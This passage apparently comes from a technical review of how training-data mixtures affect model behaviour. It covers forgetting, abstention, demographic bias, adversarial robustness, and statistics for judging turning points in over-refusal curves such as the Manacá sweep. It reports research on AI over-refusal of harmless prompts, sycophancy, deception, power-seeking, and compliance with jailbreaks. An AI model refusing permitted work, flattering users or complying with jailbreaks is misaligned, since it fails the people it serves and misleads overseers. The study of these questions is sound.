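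A habit of guessing explains less well why models forget facts they once knew. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model to assign fictional places to real countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. The model knew neither kind beforehand, so a general habit of guessing should have lowered accuracy on real places by the same amount with either kind. With 10,000 fictional places, accuracy on real ones fell by 10.3 points when the names were realistic but only 2.1 points when they were random identifiers. With a million, it fell by 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for identifiers.

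Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations. In their mathematical model, forgetting depends on the number of new facts multiplied by the mean squared similarity between new and old names, so halving the similarity has the same effect as learning a quarter as many facts. The measured similarities to real cities averaged 0.71 for realistic names and 0.45 for identifiers. With those values, a million identifiers should cause more forgetting than 10,000 realistic names, but they caused less. Kaplan and colleagues describe the model as qualitative, and they measured similarity at the network's last layer, which may not be the similarity that matters. The experiment is still good evidence for interference.

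Limited memory could also cause models to make false statements. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) trained tiny transformers to distinguish facts from non-facts. Giving facts more weight in training made the models confidently treat many more non-facts as true. This effect is also steady, and it suggests that examples of non-facts matter even when every label is correct.

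Mismatched labels can also teach a model to abstain when it should not. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies two causes. One question can be labeled with a real answer while a very similar one is labeled "I don't know". The model's knowledge also changes during fine-tuning, so it may learn the answer to a question that is still labeled "I don't know". *GRAIT* (2025) reduced the first problem by choosing the known questions that the model answered most reliably, but could not eliminate unnecessary abstention.

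Models seem to abstain sometimes just because they are given the option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), GPT-5.4-nano answered 61.9% of a set of logic problems correctly when it could not abstain, and abstained on 69.4% of them when it could. So on at least 31% of the problems, it abstained when given the option but answered correctly without it, though some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

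### Sycophancy and the amount of training data

Published experiments that vary the amount of training data meant to reduce sycophancy are hard to find. The usual method is to train a model to give the true answer whatever the user believes. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes a version that leaves out questions the model cannot already answer and mixes the rest with ordinary instructions. This filtering should avoid teaching the model to contradict users with guesses, but it does not determine how much of the remaining data to use.

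The closest sweep runs in the opposite direction. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied DPO to increasing amounts of ordinary preference data unrelated to agreeing with users. Sycophancy rose with the number of examples, then leveled off at about 75,000, less than 30% of the full dataset, where it matched that of the fully trained model.

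In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise and test 1,601 training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception, concealing uncertainty and hallucination (here, making claims that a given source did not support). Each method trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and the method's score combined several benchmarks.

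Methods that used more data mostly did not score better. For seven of the ten failures, the rank correlation between training-set size and score was between −0.12 and 0.11. It was 0.66 for hallucination, but the highest-scoring tenth of methods used barely more data than the lowest-scoring tenth, with averages of 2,845 and 2,730 examples. Only methods against power-seeking clearly benefited from more data, with averages of 530 examples in the highest-scoring tenth and 286 in the lowest.

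The kind of training mattered more in a separate benchmark of social sycophancy. The best methods limited to supervised fine-tuning closed less than 2% of the gap to a perfect score, whether they used public data or data the agents designed themselves. The best unrestricted method closed 33%. Each condition had only one run, but the difference is large.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner caution that their comparison of training-set sizes is observational. The methods also differed in training objectives, data filtering and settings, so adding data to a given method might still help. The sizes came from the agents' written descriptions, not from the code they ran.

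A rank correlation can also miss a turning point. If scores improved up to 500 examples and then declined, the low-scoring methods would include some trained on very small datasets and some trained on very large ones, and the correlation could be close to zero. Training one fixed method on several amounts of data would reveal such a curve.

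## Experiments on demographic bias and robustness

As a group's share of the training data rises, its own error usually falls. In a training set of fixed size, other groups lose examples and their errors rise. The average error and the gap between groups can therefore reverse direction as the share rises, even though each group's error moves only one way. Researchers have studied these effects mainly in classifiers, which assign an image or text to a category and take little enough compute to retrain at many different shares.

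### How one share moves several measures

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error for group g as

σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number. The first term covers what the model can learn only from the group itself, and the second covers what it can learn from anyone. The constant δ is error that no amount of data removes.

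In an invented example, group A makes up 10% of the people a model will serve and group B makes up 90%. The training set has 10,000 examples, σ² is 5 and p is 0.5 for both groups, and the other terms are zero.

| Group A's share of training data | Group A's error | Group B's error | Gap (points) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.4% | 5.1% | 17.2 | 6.9% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 10.5 | 6.3% |
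| 18.8% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 6.0 | 6.1% |
| 50% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 0.0 | 7.1% |
| 80% | 5.6% | 11.2% | 5.6 | 10.6% |

Average error is lowest when group A has 18.8% of the data, but the gap closes only at 50%. Rolf and colleagues prove that, under this model, average error is lowest when each group's share is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is the group's share of the population. If two groups are equally hard to learn, the smaller one should get more than its population share but less than half. If σ² were twice as large for group A, the best share for average error would rise to 26.8%, and the gap would close only at 80%, so equal numbers of examples would still leave group A with higher error.

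An addition sweep, in which a developer keeps 9,000 examples from group B and adds more from group A, gives different curves. Group B's error stays at 5.3% and average error falls steadily. The gap between the groups' error rates is still non-monotonic, because it shrinks to zero when group A also has 9,000 examples and then grows again in group A's favour, although neither group's error increases.

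### Sweeps over group shares

Rolf and colleagues ran replacement sweeps on five datasets, with ten trials at each group share. In one dataset, a network classified photographs by whether the subject travels by air or land, and the groups were animals and vehicles. Average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training data. In a skin-cancer dataset, it rose sharply when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. Away from these extremes, average error was nearly flat while the errors of the separate groups kept changing. A developer can therefore often reduce error for the worse-served group with little increase in average error.

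The exact share is hard to choose. Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to small pilot samples of book reviews and estimated the share that would minimise the worse group's error in a larger dataset. For a dataset eight times the size of the pilot, the estimates ranged from 0.002% to 82% across ten pilots.

A model's accuracy on some groups hardly depends on their share of the fine-tuning data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned classifiers with group shares from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, keeping the dataset size fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A skin-image model, by contrast, was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when its fine-tuning data excluded that source.

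They propose that a group's share matters when the model represents that group differently from others with the same correct label. They measured this separation on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They prove that if the separation is at most ε, changing the shares alters a group's accuracy by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. This bound is loose. It would allow a change of roughly 17 percentage points for red and green handwritten digits, yet accuracy barely depended on colour. Separation also correlated with sensitivity to group shares across medical images and online comments, which is stronger evidence for the explanation.

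These results provide little evidence about turning points, because Alloula and colleagues summarised each curve by the slope of a straight line. More flexible curves gave unstable fits. Alloula and colleagues do cite two medical-imaging studies in which accuracy on women's images stayed constant, or sometimes fell, as the share of women's images rose.

### Repeating a small group's examples

When a group has little data, a developer can raise its share by repeating its examples. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest. One task was to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures, or 0.9%, show blond men.

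One common remedy, upsampling, draws blond and non-blond pictures equally often. This raises the share of pictures showing blond men to 2.9% and makes each blond picture appear 5.7 times as often as each non-blond one. Over 20 training passes of the usual length, each picture of a blond man would appear about 67 times.

Repeating the 1,387 pictures of blond men can help at first by discouraging the model from treating "male" as a sign of "not blond". But a large network can also memorise these pictures, and details of those faces do not help it classify new ones. Worst-group accuracy collapsed as training continued, ending no better than without balancing. The same happened when BERT, a small language model, was trained to detect toxic comments. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, and well-timed early stopping appears to prevent it.

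Another remedy discards non-blond pictures until the two classes are equal in size. Blond men again make up 2.9% of the data, but their pictures appear no more often than anyone else's. Worst-group accuracy improved, so the share alone cannot explain the collapse. But worst-group accuracy fell in a bird dataset, where discarding data this way would cut the number of landbirds photographed over water from 184 to about 56.

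LaBonte and colleagues then combined the methods by discarding part of the larger class and applying upsampling to the remaining data. The best class ratio after discarding was 2:1 for birds, 3:1 for toxic comments and 1:1 for hair colour. For birds, the combination reached 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone. With only three runs each, that difference is weak evidence for an intermediate optimum.

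Studies of language-model pretraining have found similar limits to repetition. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) reports experiments that repeated Arabic text up to 100 times. For a 1.43-billion-parameter model, validation loss was lowest after 24 passes through 25 million tokens, but after only 8 passes through 2 billion tokens. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) covers German, French, Swahili and mathematical text, and reports that the best number of passes grew with the length of training and shrank as the amount of repeated text grew. These results reproduce the pattern in which repetition first helps and then leads to overfitting, but not its effect on how models treat groups of people.

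Upsampling languages with little data can steadily reduce errors in those languages across the range tested. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which presents a speech-recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, varied the strength of this upsampling. Errors in the languages with little data kept falling as upsampling increased, and were lowest when every language was sampled equally.

### Misleading cues from an added source

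Adding new data can also hurt performance without any repetition. Rolf and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on 16,965 images, 7,401 of them from a single study in which every image was benign. On images from the other studies, leaving that study out raised the probability that the model ranked a malignant image above a benign one from 0.890 to 0.905. One possible reason is that the model had learned to associate the study's style of image with benign lesions.

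Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this kind of explanation on chest X-rays from four hospital collections. They trained models on data from either one hospital or two, and tested both models on both hospitals. They divided patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital, and reported accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%. With the total number of images held fixed, it lowered worst-group accuracy in 51%.

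A model can come to use the hospital as a cue in four steps:

1. Hospitals have different rates of disease. Pneumonia appears in 6.82% of X-rays in a collection called MIMIC, but in only 1.31% of those in another, NIH.
2. X-rays reveal where they came from. From a central square of just 8 by 8 pixels, a network identified the right collection out of four 73% of the time.
3. Combining the collections makes the hospital predictive. An X-ray from MIMIC is about five times as likely to show pneumonia as one from NIH, so using that fact reduces training error.
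4. The model becomes more reluctant to diagnose pneumonia at NIH and misses more of the patients there who have it.

Bayes' rule shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an ideal classifier diagnoses pneumonia whenever the probability of pneumonia exceeds one half. If it is trained on MIMIC alone, it makes the diagnosis only when the evidence is more than about 14 times as likely with pneumonia as without it. If it is also trained on NIH images and can recognise them, this threshold rises to about 75 for NIH patients. If it cannot tell the hospitals apart, the threshold still rises to about 19, because the combined data contain a smaller share of pneumonia cases than MIMIC alone.

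Using the hospital in this way improves average accuracy on the combined data because nearly all NIH patients don't have pneumonia, but it harms the few NIH patients who do. Average accuracy can therefore rise while worst-group accuracy falls.

The error patterns mostly fit this account. In 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose for patients whom a guess based on the hospital would classify correctly and fell for the others. Compton and colleagues also point out that in 44 of the 47 cases, the worst group was one that such a guess would misclassify. This is weaker evidence, because the same was true in 48 of the 61 cases where worst-group accuracy did not fall.

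Balancing the disease rates often helped but did not always remove the harm. The researchers removed healthy patients from the data of the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates matched. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had done harm, balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture 45 times, but only 33 of those balanced mixtures beat training on a single hospital. In the 61 cases where adding the data had not done harm, balancing made results worse 26 times, probably because it discarded data. The experiment tested only none or all of the second hospital's data, so a smaller amount might have helped in some of the harmful cases.

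### Training classifiers to resist attacks

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to answer correctly even after an attacker has altered the input by up to a set amount, ε. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) varied the amount of training data, rather than the share of one kind, and found that its effect on such a classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs depends on the strength of the attack.

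One of their examples shows why. It has N columns, each containing a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The classifier sets a boundary in each column and labels everything above it positive. If a column has no training data, its boundary stays at zero and the classifier labels both points correctly.

Now suppose that the training data include the positive point in one column. To protect it from an attack of strength ε, the classifier must put the boundary no higher than μ − ε. If ε is less than 2μ, the negative point is still below the boundary and remains correct. If ε is greater than 2μ, the boundary drops below the negative point, which the classifier then labels positive. Every column that the training data reach therefore adds a mistake. The expected error after n examples is

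½[1 − (1 − 1/N)^n].

With ten columns, the error is 5% after one example, about 33% after ten and nearly 50% after fifty. More data only increases the error in this case, because each new example gives the classifier another point to overprotect.

Min and colleagues simulated two overlapping classes with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1 each. For attacks of strength 0.5 or less, error on ordinary inputs fell as the amount of data grew, apart from the first few examples. For medium strengths, between 0.7 and 1.0, error rose and then fell. For strengths above 1, it kept rising.

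The attack in effect moves each class towards the other. At a strength of 0.8, the class averages end up only 0.4 apart, so a classifier trained on a small sample can easily put the boundary in the wrong place, though more data eventually corrects this. Above 1, the classes swap sides, and the classifier gets the most training points right under attack by giving nearly every input the same label.

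Min and colleagues also state a theorem that, with a linear loss and a medium attack, error falls, rises and falls again. The proof appears to contain a mistake. In one dimension, let u be the average over the training set of input times label, where each label is 1 or −1. The classifier's weight w, which must lie between −W and W, should maximise wu − ε|w|. When u is between −ε and ε, the best weight is zero, but the proof uses W or −W, whichever has the opposite sign to u.

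With the correct weight, more data always helps if the attack is weaker than the class average μ. If it is stronger, more data first helps and then hurts. For example, with μ = 1, a standard deviation of 2 and an attack strength of 1.2, loss is lowest at four training examples. The results for the simulated classes above do not depend on the faulty formula, so they are still evidence that the effect of more data can change direction under a medium attack.

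### Languages, synthetic data and bias in language models

Recent language-model studies reproduce some of the classifier results, most clearly the difference between replacing data and adding it. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche et al., 2025) varied the share of English in models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters, trained on text in 30 languages. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, loss in the other languages was stable up to about 40% English and then rose. With English added to a constant 90 billion tokens of other languages, loss in those languages was largely unaffected even at 60% English. The rise in the first experiment therefore came from removing text in other languages, not from adding English.

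Later training can move or remove such a turning point. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026) describes models that search text in many languages. After pretraining alone, scores on two multilingual benchmarks improved as the share of English in the pretraining data rose to 60%, then dropped sharply at higher shares. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 20% English did considerably better than the 60% model on one of those benchmarks. Both studies measured general performance, not bias against speakers of any language.

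*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tests whether balancing references to men and women reduces gender bias in small language models. For every sentence containing a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, which enlarged the training text by about 59%. Bias normally grew during pretraining, but the balanced text largely prevented this. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only slightly, so most of the benefit came from the balancing. The experiment tested only one level of balancing, so it could not have found a turning point in the effect.

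Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the 4chan experiments, ran the closest language-model sweep over biased data in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write synthetic training data with various gender and cultural biases. They then fine-tuned the same model on mixtures of a fixed total size, with this data making up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%.

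| Measure | Effect of adding the synthetic data |
|---|---|
| Identifying professions from men's biographies | Accuracy rose |
| Identifying professions from women's biographies | Accuracy fell |
| Recommended salaries | Rose for both, but more for men |
| Tasks directly about bias, such as detecting misogyny | Scores fell, and fell further at larger shares |
| Less closely related tasks, such as detecting hate speech | Scores generally improved at 10% and 20% |

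Only the last row suggests a turning point. At 50%, the improvement persisted for Spanish but not in general. The researchers suggest that some biased text helps a model recognise cultural nuances, similar to the idea that some exposure to toxic text helps it recognise toxicity. But the gain was in classification scores rather than fair treatment. The fine-tuning sets were also small (2,833 examples for culture and 3,600 for gender).

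When the prompts gave no instructions about gender, the Llama model wrote more biographies of women than of men for five of the six professions, so a shortage of examples about women does not explain the gender results. The content of those biographies must have mattered more than their number. Gadhia and Hoyle (2026) reach a similar conclusion about Olmo 3 in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. The model's SFT data contain 7.7% more female than male tokens, a surplus they judge too small to explain the gender differences in its stories.

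The direction of the effect can also differ between models. When Li, Chen and their co-authors replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with biased synthetic ones and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the mixture, the salaries it recommended rose for women and fell for men. They suggest that earlier training for fairness had made the model favour under-represented groups. The dataset was about 25 times as large as the one in the Llama gender experiments, so the model may not be the only cause of the difference.

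Synthetic data can steadily reduce performance even when it is not deliberately biased. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) reports fine-tuning experiments on models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. At a fixed dataset size, performance on two tasks gradually declined as the share of model-written text grew, whether or not that text made the data more diverse.

None of these language-model studies tests the hospital result or the effect of attack strength. Dubiński and Clarke and their colleagues came closest to the hospital cue with models that tied bad behaviour to a topic or a name, but they planted the cue on purpose. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* is the closest match for attacks. It reports over-refusal after training on jailbreaks, but did not vary the number of jailbreaks. A direct test would be to train models on increasing numbers of weak, medium and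 strong jailbreaks and measure over-refusal at each point.

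## Telling a turning point from noise

A published turning point often depends on a small difference between two neighbouring points in a sweep. The over-refusal curve in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* is a useful example because its developers, at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, published their data, recipe and doubts.

### Two refusals against four

The developers ran the sweep after a failed attempt at safety training. They had added refusal examples while keeping only 200 general examples, which cut the general share of the mixture from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. They then trained six models on the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, varying the general share from 10% to 60% of the mixture. They tested each model on 34 prompts it should have answered.

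| General data | Refusals out of 34 | Over-refusal | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 32.4% | 19.1% to 49.2% |
| 30% | 5 | 14.7% | 6.4% to 30.1% |
| 40% | 3 | 8.8% | 3.0% to 23.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 5.9% | 1.6% to 19.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 11.8% | 4.7% to 26.6% |

(The count at 30% follows from the paper's combined score for that point. The rate at 20% lay between the first two rows.) A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count, and it works better for small counts than the usual "plus or minus" formula. For an observed rate p on n prompts, with z = 1.96, its ends are

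[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The fall from 11 refusals to 2 is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.01 on Fisher's exact test), but the rise from 2 to 4 easily could be (p is about 0.67). A paired test, which looks only at prompts that the two models handled differently, is often more sensitive. Even in the most favourable case, where two prompts changed from answered to refused and none changed back, it gives a p-value of 0.5. A p-value below 0.05 would require at least six changes, all in the same direction.

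To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 5.9% and 11.8%, an unpaired comparison needs roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.059 × 0.941 + 0.118 × 0.882] / 0.059² ≈ 360

prompts per point. A paired comparison could need as few as 130 if no prompt changed in the opposite direction. The developers recommend 150 to 300. They had already written 184 over-refusal prompts for their final evaluation, but they did not use them for the sweep.

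They acknowledge the small sample and the single training run per point, but they hesitate to dismiss the rise because it appeared for both plainly harmless prompts and sensitive but legitimate ones. The rise consisted of two extra refusals, one for each type of prompt.

Their final model is better evidence of how large the noise is. Its training mixture was 48.3% general data and apparently contained the same number of refusals and helpful answers as the mixtures in the sweep. The final model refused 4 of 34 prompts, while the 50% model refused 2. Two models trained on nearly identical mixtures therefore differed by as much as the supposed turn.

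### Why more prompts cannot replace more training runs

Testing on more prompts gives a better estimate of one model's refusal rate. It gives no information about how much that rate would change if the developer trained again with a different random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. The variance of a single measured point is roughly

τ² + p(1 − p)/n

where τ is the standard deviation of the true rate across training runs. Only the second term shrinks as prompts are added. As an invented example, let p be 10% and τ be 3 percentage points, and give each run its own prompts.

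| Runs per point | Prompts per run | Standard error of the difference between two points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 8.4 points |
| 1 | 360 | 4.8 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 34 | 3.8 points |
| 5 | 360 | 2.1 points |

With one training run per mixture proportion, a rise of 5.9 points never reaches two standard errors, no matter how many prompts the developer uses. Five runs with 34 prompts each do better than one run with 10,000. The estimate of 360 prompts is a minimum because it assumes that training runs do not vary.

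Real training runs vary by similar amounts. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions with five seeds per setup and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. López-Ávila and colleagues compared two seeds for three refusal mixtures. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 percentage points for unsafe responses but 8.0 for over-refusal on XSTest, so the measure that changed direction in the Manacá sweep is also one of the least stable.

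In the largest study of this kind, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three pretraining seeds per dataset and two post-training seeds per pretrained model. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the 150 models complied with jailbreaks, the pretraining seed for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the dataset's share. But each model answered about 3,200 prompts 20 times, so a shortage of prompts cannot explain the variation between seeds. Neighbouring mixtures in a sweep usually differ much less than these datasets do, so seeds may account for an even larger share of the variation there.

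Random sampling of answers also adds noise. *The Instability of Safety* finds that judging a model from one answer per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Sampling several answers per prompt reduces this error, but not the noise from differences between training runs.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a mean flip rate between refusing and complying of 19.4% at a sampling temperature of 1.0, compared with 7.8% at temperature zero.

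### Why the lowest point looks better than it is

Suppose six mixtures all had a true over-refusal rate of 10%, and a developer tested each on 34 separate prompts. The lowest of the six measured rates would average about 4%. It would come from one of the four middle mixtures about two-thirds of the time, so a flat curve would often appear to have a turning point.

Testing every model on the same prompts reduces this bias, because an unusually hard prompt affects all the scores. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, compared eight settings for running one 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. With 64 questions in total, the best score was 18.9 points too high on average when each setting had its own eight questions, but only 3.1 points too high when all eight settings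 shared the 64. However, they did not retrain the model, and sharing prompts cannot remove the random variation between separate training runs.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the expected overstatement when the errors average zero:

(1 − h²)σκ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are scores (about 1.27 for six), and h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences. If h² were 49%, the same as the dataset's share in the jailbreak study, about half of the best mixture's apparent advantage over the average would disappear on retesting. A developer can check for this by retraining the best mixture and its two neighbours with new seeds, then comparing them on new prompts.

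### Tests for a U-shape

Researchers often fit a quadratic curve, y = α + βx + γx², and report a U-shape if γ is significantly positive and the minimum, at x = −β/(2γ), lies inside the tested range. Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, show that this test is too weak. A quadratic fitted to a curve that falls steeply and then levels off also has a positive γ, and its minimum can land inside the range even if the true curve never rises.

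Their test for a U shape requires the fitted curve to slope significantly downwards at the lowest x and significantly upwards at the highest. For a quadratic with linear coefficient β and squared coefficient γ, the slope at each end is β + 2γx, and the less significant of the two slopes determines the result. At the 5% level, this is equivalent to checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the turning point lies entirely inside the tested range.

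The Manacá curve fails this test. A rough quadratic fit to the five points in the table has its minimum at about 47% general data. The slope is 2.3 standard errors below zero at 10% general data, but only 0.9 standard errors above zero at 60%. These standard errors include only the error from having 34 prompts.

Simonsohn (2017) argues in *Two-lines* that the Lind and Mehlum test is valid only if the true relationship is quadratic. For example, in the sweep by Pham and colleagues, attack success fell at every step, from about 58% with no safety examples to 7.1% with 1,000. A quadratic fitted to those eight averages has its minimum near 690 examples, where it predicts an impossible attack success rate of −3%. It passes the Lind and Mehlum test with a p-value of about 0.01, even though the data never rise. The steep initial fall forces the fitted curve to bend upwards at the other end.

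Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, found the same problem in a study claiming that moderate use of AI makes workers most creative. The apparent decline at high use disappeared when he left out the workers who used AI least.

His alternative fits one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values. It reports a U-shape only if the lines slope in opposite directions and each slope is significant on its own. An algorithm chooses the breakpoint to strengthen the statistical evidence for the weaker line. The lines need not meet, since each only estimates an average slope. The standard errors must allow for noise that varies across the range of x. On the Pham data, both lines would slope downwards wherever the break fell, so the test would not report a U-shape.

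Both tests need several mixture proportions on each side of the suspected turn and repeated training runs at each one. The Lind and Mehlum test also needs a curve close to a quadratic. The Manacá sweep has only one point beyond its minimum. A second line through the 50% and 60% points would fit them perfectly, so there would be no way to estimate how much training runs vary. Treating all 68 answers as separate observations would give a standard error, but that error would describe only those two trained models.

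### Measurement errors that can bend a curve

Repeated runs do not help if the measurement error changes with the mixture. One possible cause is a judge model that fails to score some answers. The Manacá developers used Claude to grade answers to a Portuguese version of MT-Bench and found that it never scored two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer. Eight of their earlier evaluation files had the same gap. Because the same two scores were missing for every model, the results were less precise but did not favour any mixture.

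A false turning point could appear if the judge declined to score answers more often as they became more harmful. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are harmful and the judge scores all 100, giving a rate of 20%. If another mixture produces 40 harmful answers out of 100 and the judge declines to score 30 of them, the measured rate falls to 10 out of 70, or 14%, even though the true rate has doubled to 40%.

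Judges differ greatly in how often they decline. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 judges which of two passages was more relevant to a question about COVID-19. One declined 24.7% of the time, another 5.1%, and the other 23 never did. The *JudgeSense* team recorded refusals separately from unreadable output. López-Ávila and colleagues, by contrast, counted any output without the expected refusal label as a non-refusal, which could make over-refusal look lower than it was.

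Keyword searches for phrases such as "I cannot" can also mislead. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a keyword search missed 41 of the 94 refusals that human annotators identified, mostly because the models declined indirectly. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), by contrast, 4 of 67 responses flagged by a filter were substantive answers that contained a refusal phrase. If more general data leads a model to refuse in more varied words, a keyword search could show over-refusal falling when only the wording had changed.

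The size of such errors can depend on training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares string matching with LlamaGuard-3, a classifier of harmful content, on XSTest. For a Gemma model after SFT, the over-refusal rate was 36.0% by string matching and 0.0% by LlamaGuard-3. For the base model, the rates were 0.4% and 3.2%. LlamaGuard-3 is unsuited to measuring refusals because a refusal is safe content. A classifier trained to detect refusals does better. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), one such classifier, WildGuard, agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of XSTest responses, compared with 90.0% for string matching. Over the full set of responses, it matched the majority label of three annotators 89.5% of the time.

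The Manacá developers checked their refusal detector on the final model. It had counted 6 of 218 harmful requests as not refused, but four of those answers were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure. If the same detector scored the sweep, two misread answers would be enough to create or erase the rise at 60%.

Training length is another possible cause. The Manacá sweep kept the refusals and helpful answers fixed, so the total grew from about 2,020 examples at 10% general data to 4,550 at 60%. Every model trained for three passes, so the 60% model took about 2.25 times as many steps as the 10% model. López-Ávila and colleagues found that longer training on the same mixture could lower over-refusal while increasing harmful compliance. Some of the fall in the Manacá curve may therefore come from extra training, but that would not readily explain the rise at 60%,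 where training was longest. Training the 10% mixture for as many steps as the 60% mixture would show how much of the fall was due to length.

### A checklist for reading a published curve

- Convert the percentages into counts. How many answers make up the turn?
- Find the number of training runs at each point. Do the error bars include variation between runs, or only between prompts or sampled answers?
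- Count the points beyond the turn. A single point at the end of the range is weak evidence.
- Check whether the researchers retrained the best mixture and its neighbours and tested them on new prompts.
- Look for a test of both sides of the curve, not just a significant quadratic term.
- Compare the number of training steps at each point.
- Check how the researchers detected refusals, and whether missing or unreadable verdicts became more common as the mixture changed.
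- Ask whether the researchers predicted the turn or noticed it after looking at many measures.

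## Predicting the turning point before the full training run

Repeated training runs can separate a real turning point from noise, but few developers can afford them at full size. Researchers usually do proxy runs instead, which are small training runs on many different mixtures. They then fit a data mixing law, a formula that predicts results for untried mixtures. These laws predict a model's loss on ordinary text quite well. However, no published law appears to predict a safety measure, and one of the best-known formulas cannot produce a turning point in any single measure.

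### An exponential law for one loss

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with two domains (kinds of data), code from GitHub and general web pages. They trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixtures, from 25% to 75% code. As a domain's share grew, the model's loss on it fell along an exponential curve towards a constant. For M domains, their formula is

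L_i = c_i + k_i exp(t_i1 r_1 + t_i2 r_2 + … + t_iM r_M).

Here L_i is the loss on domain i, and r_j is domain j's share of the training data. The constant c_i is the loss that no mixture can remove, and k_i scales the rest. Each t_ij measures how domain j's data affect the loss on domain i, and a negative value means they lower it. Suppose, for example, that the loss on code is 2 + exp(−2r), where r is the share of code. The loss is then 3.00 with no code, 2.61 at 25% code and 2.37 at 50%.

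When the researchers fitted the law to five broad domains, most had little effect on one another. But dialogue helped the models predict internet text, and code and mathematics made them worse at prose.

To test the formula, Ye and colleagues trained models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages. They fitted it to 24 of the mixtures and used it to predict the losses for the other eight. The average error in the predicted loss was 0.037 on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web pages. Guessing the middle of the observed range would have given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10. Another formula, with a separate exponential for each domain, did about as well, with errors of 0.031, 0.012 and 0.005. Ye and colleagues preferred the first formula because it has fewer coefficients.

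### The shapes the law allows

If a developer gradually replaces web pages with forum posts and keeps the rest of the mixture fixed, each equal step changes the sum inside the exponential by the same amount. The predicted loss therefore rises at every step or falls at every step. The same is true along any straight line through the space of mixtures, so the loss predicted by a single exponential of this kind can level off along such a line but cannot reverse direction.

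Ye and colleagues wanted a law in which loss could change direction as a domain's proportion increased, because otherwise the best mixture would always be lopsided. They made this possible by modelling the overall loss on a mixed validation set as a weighted sum of the domain losses, some of which rise while others fall. If they don't know what the validation set contains, they assume a number of hidden domains, usually 30, and fit the weights as well.

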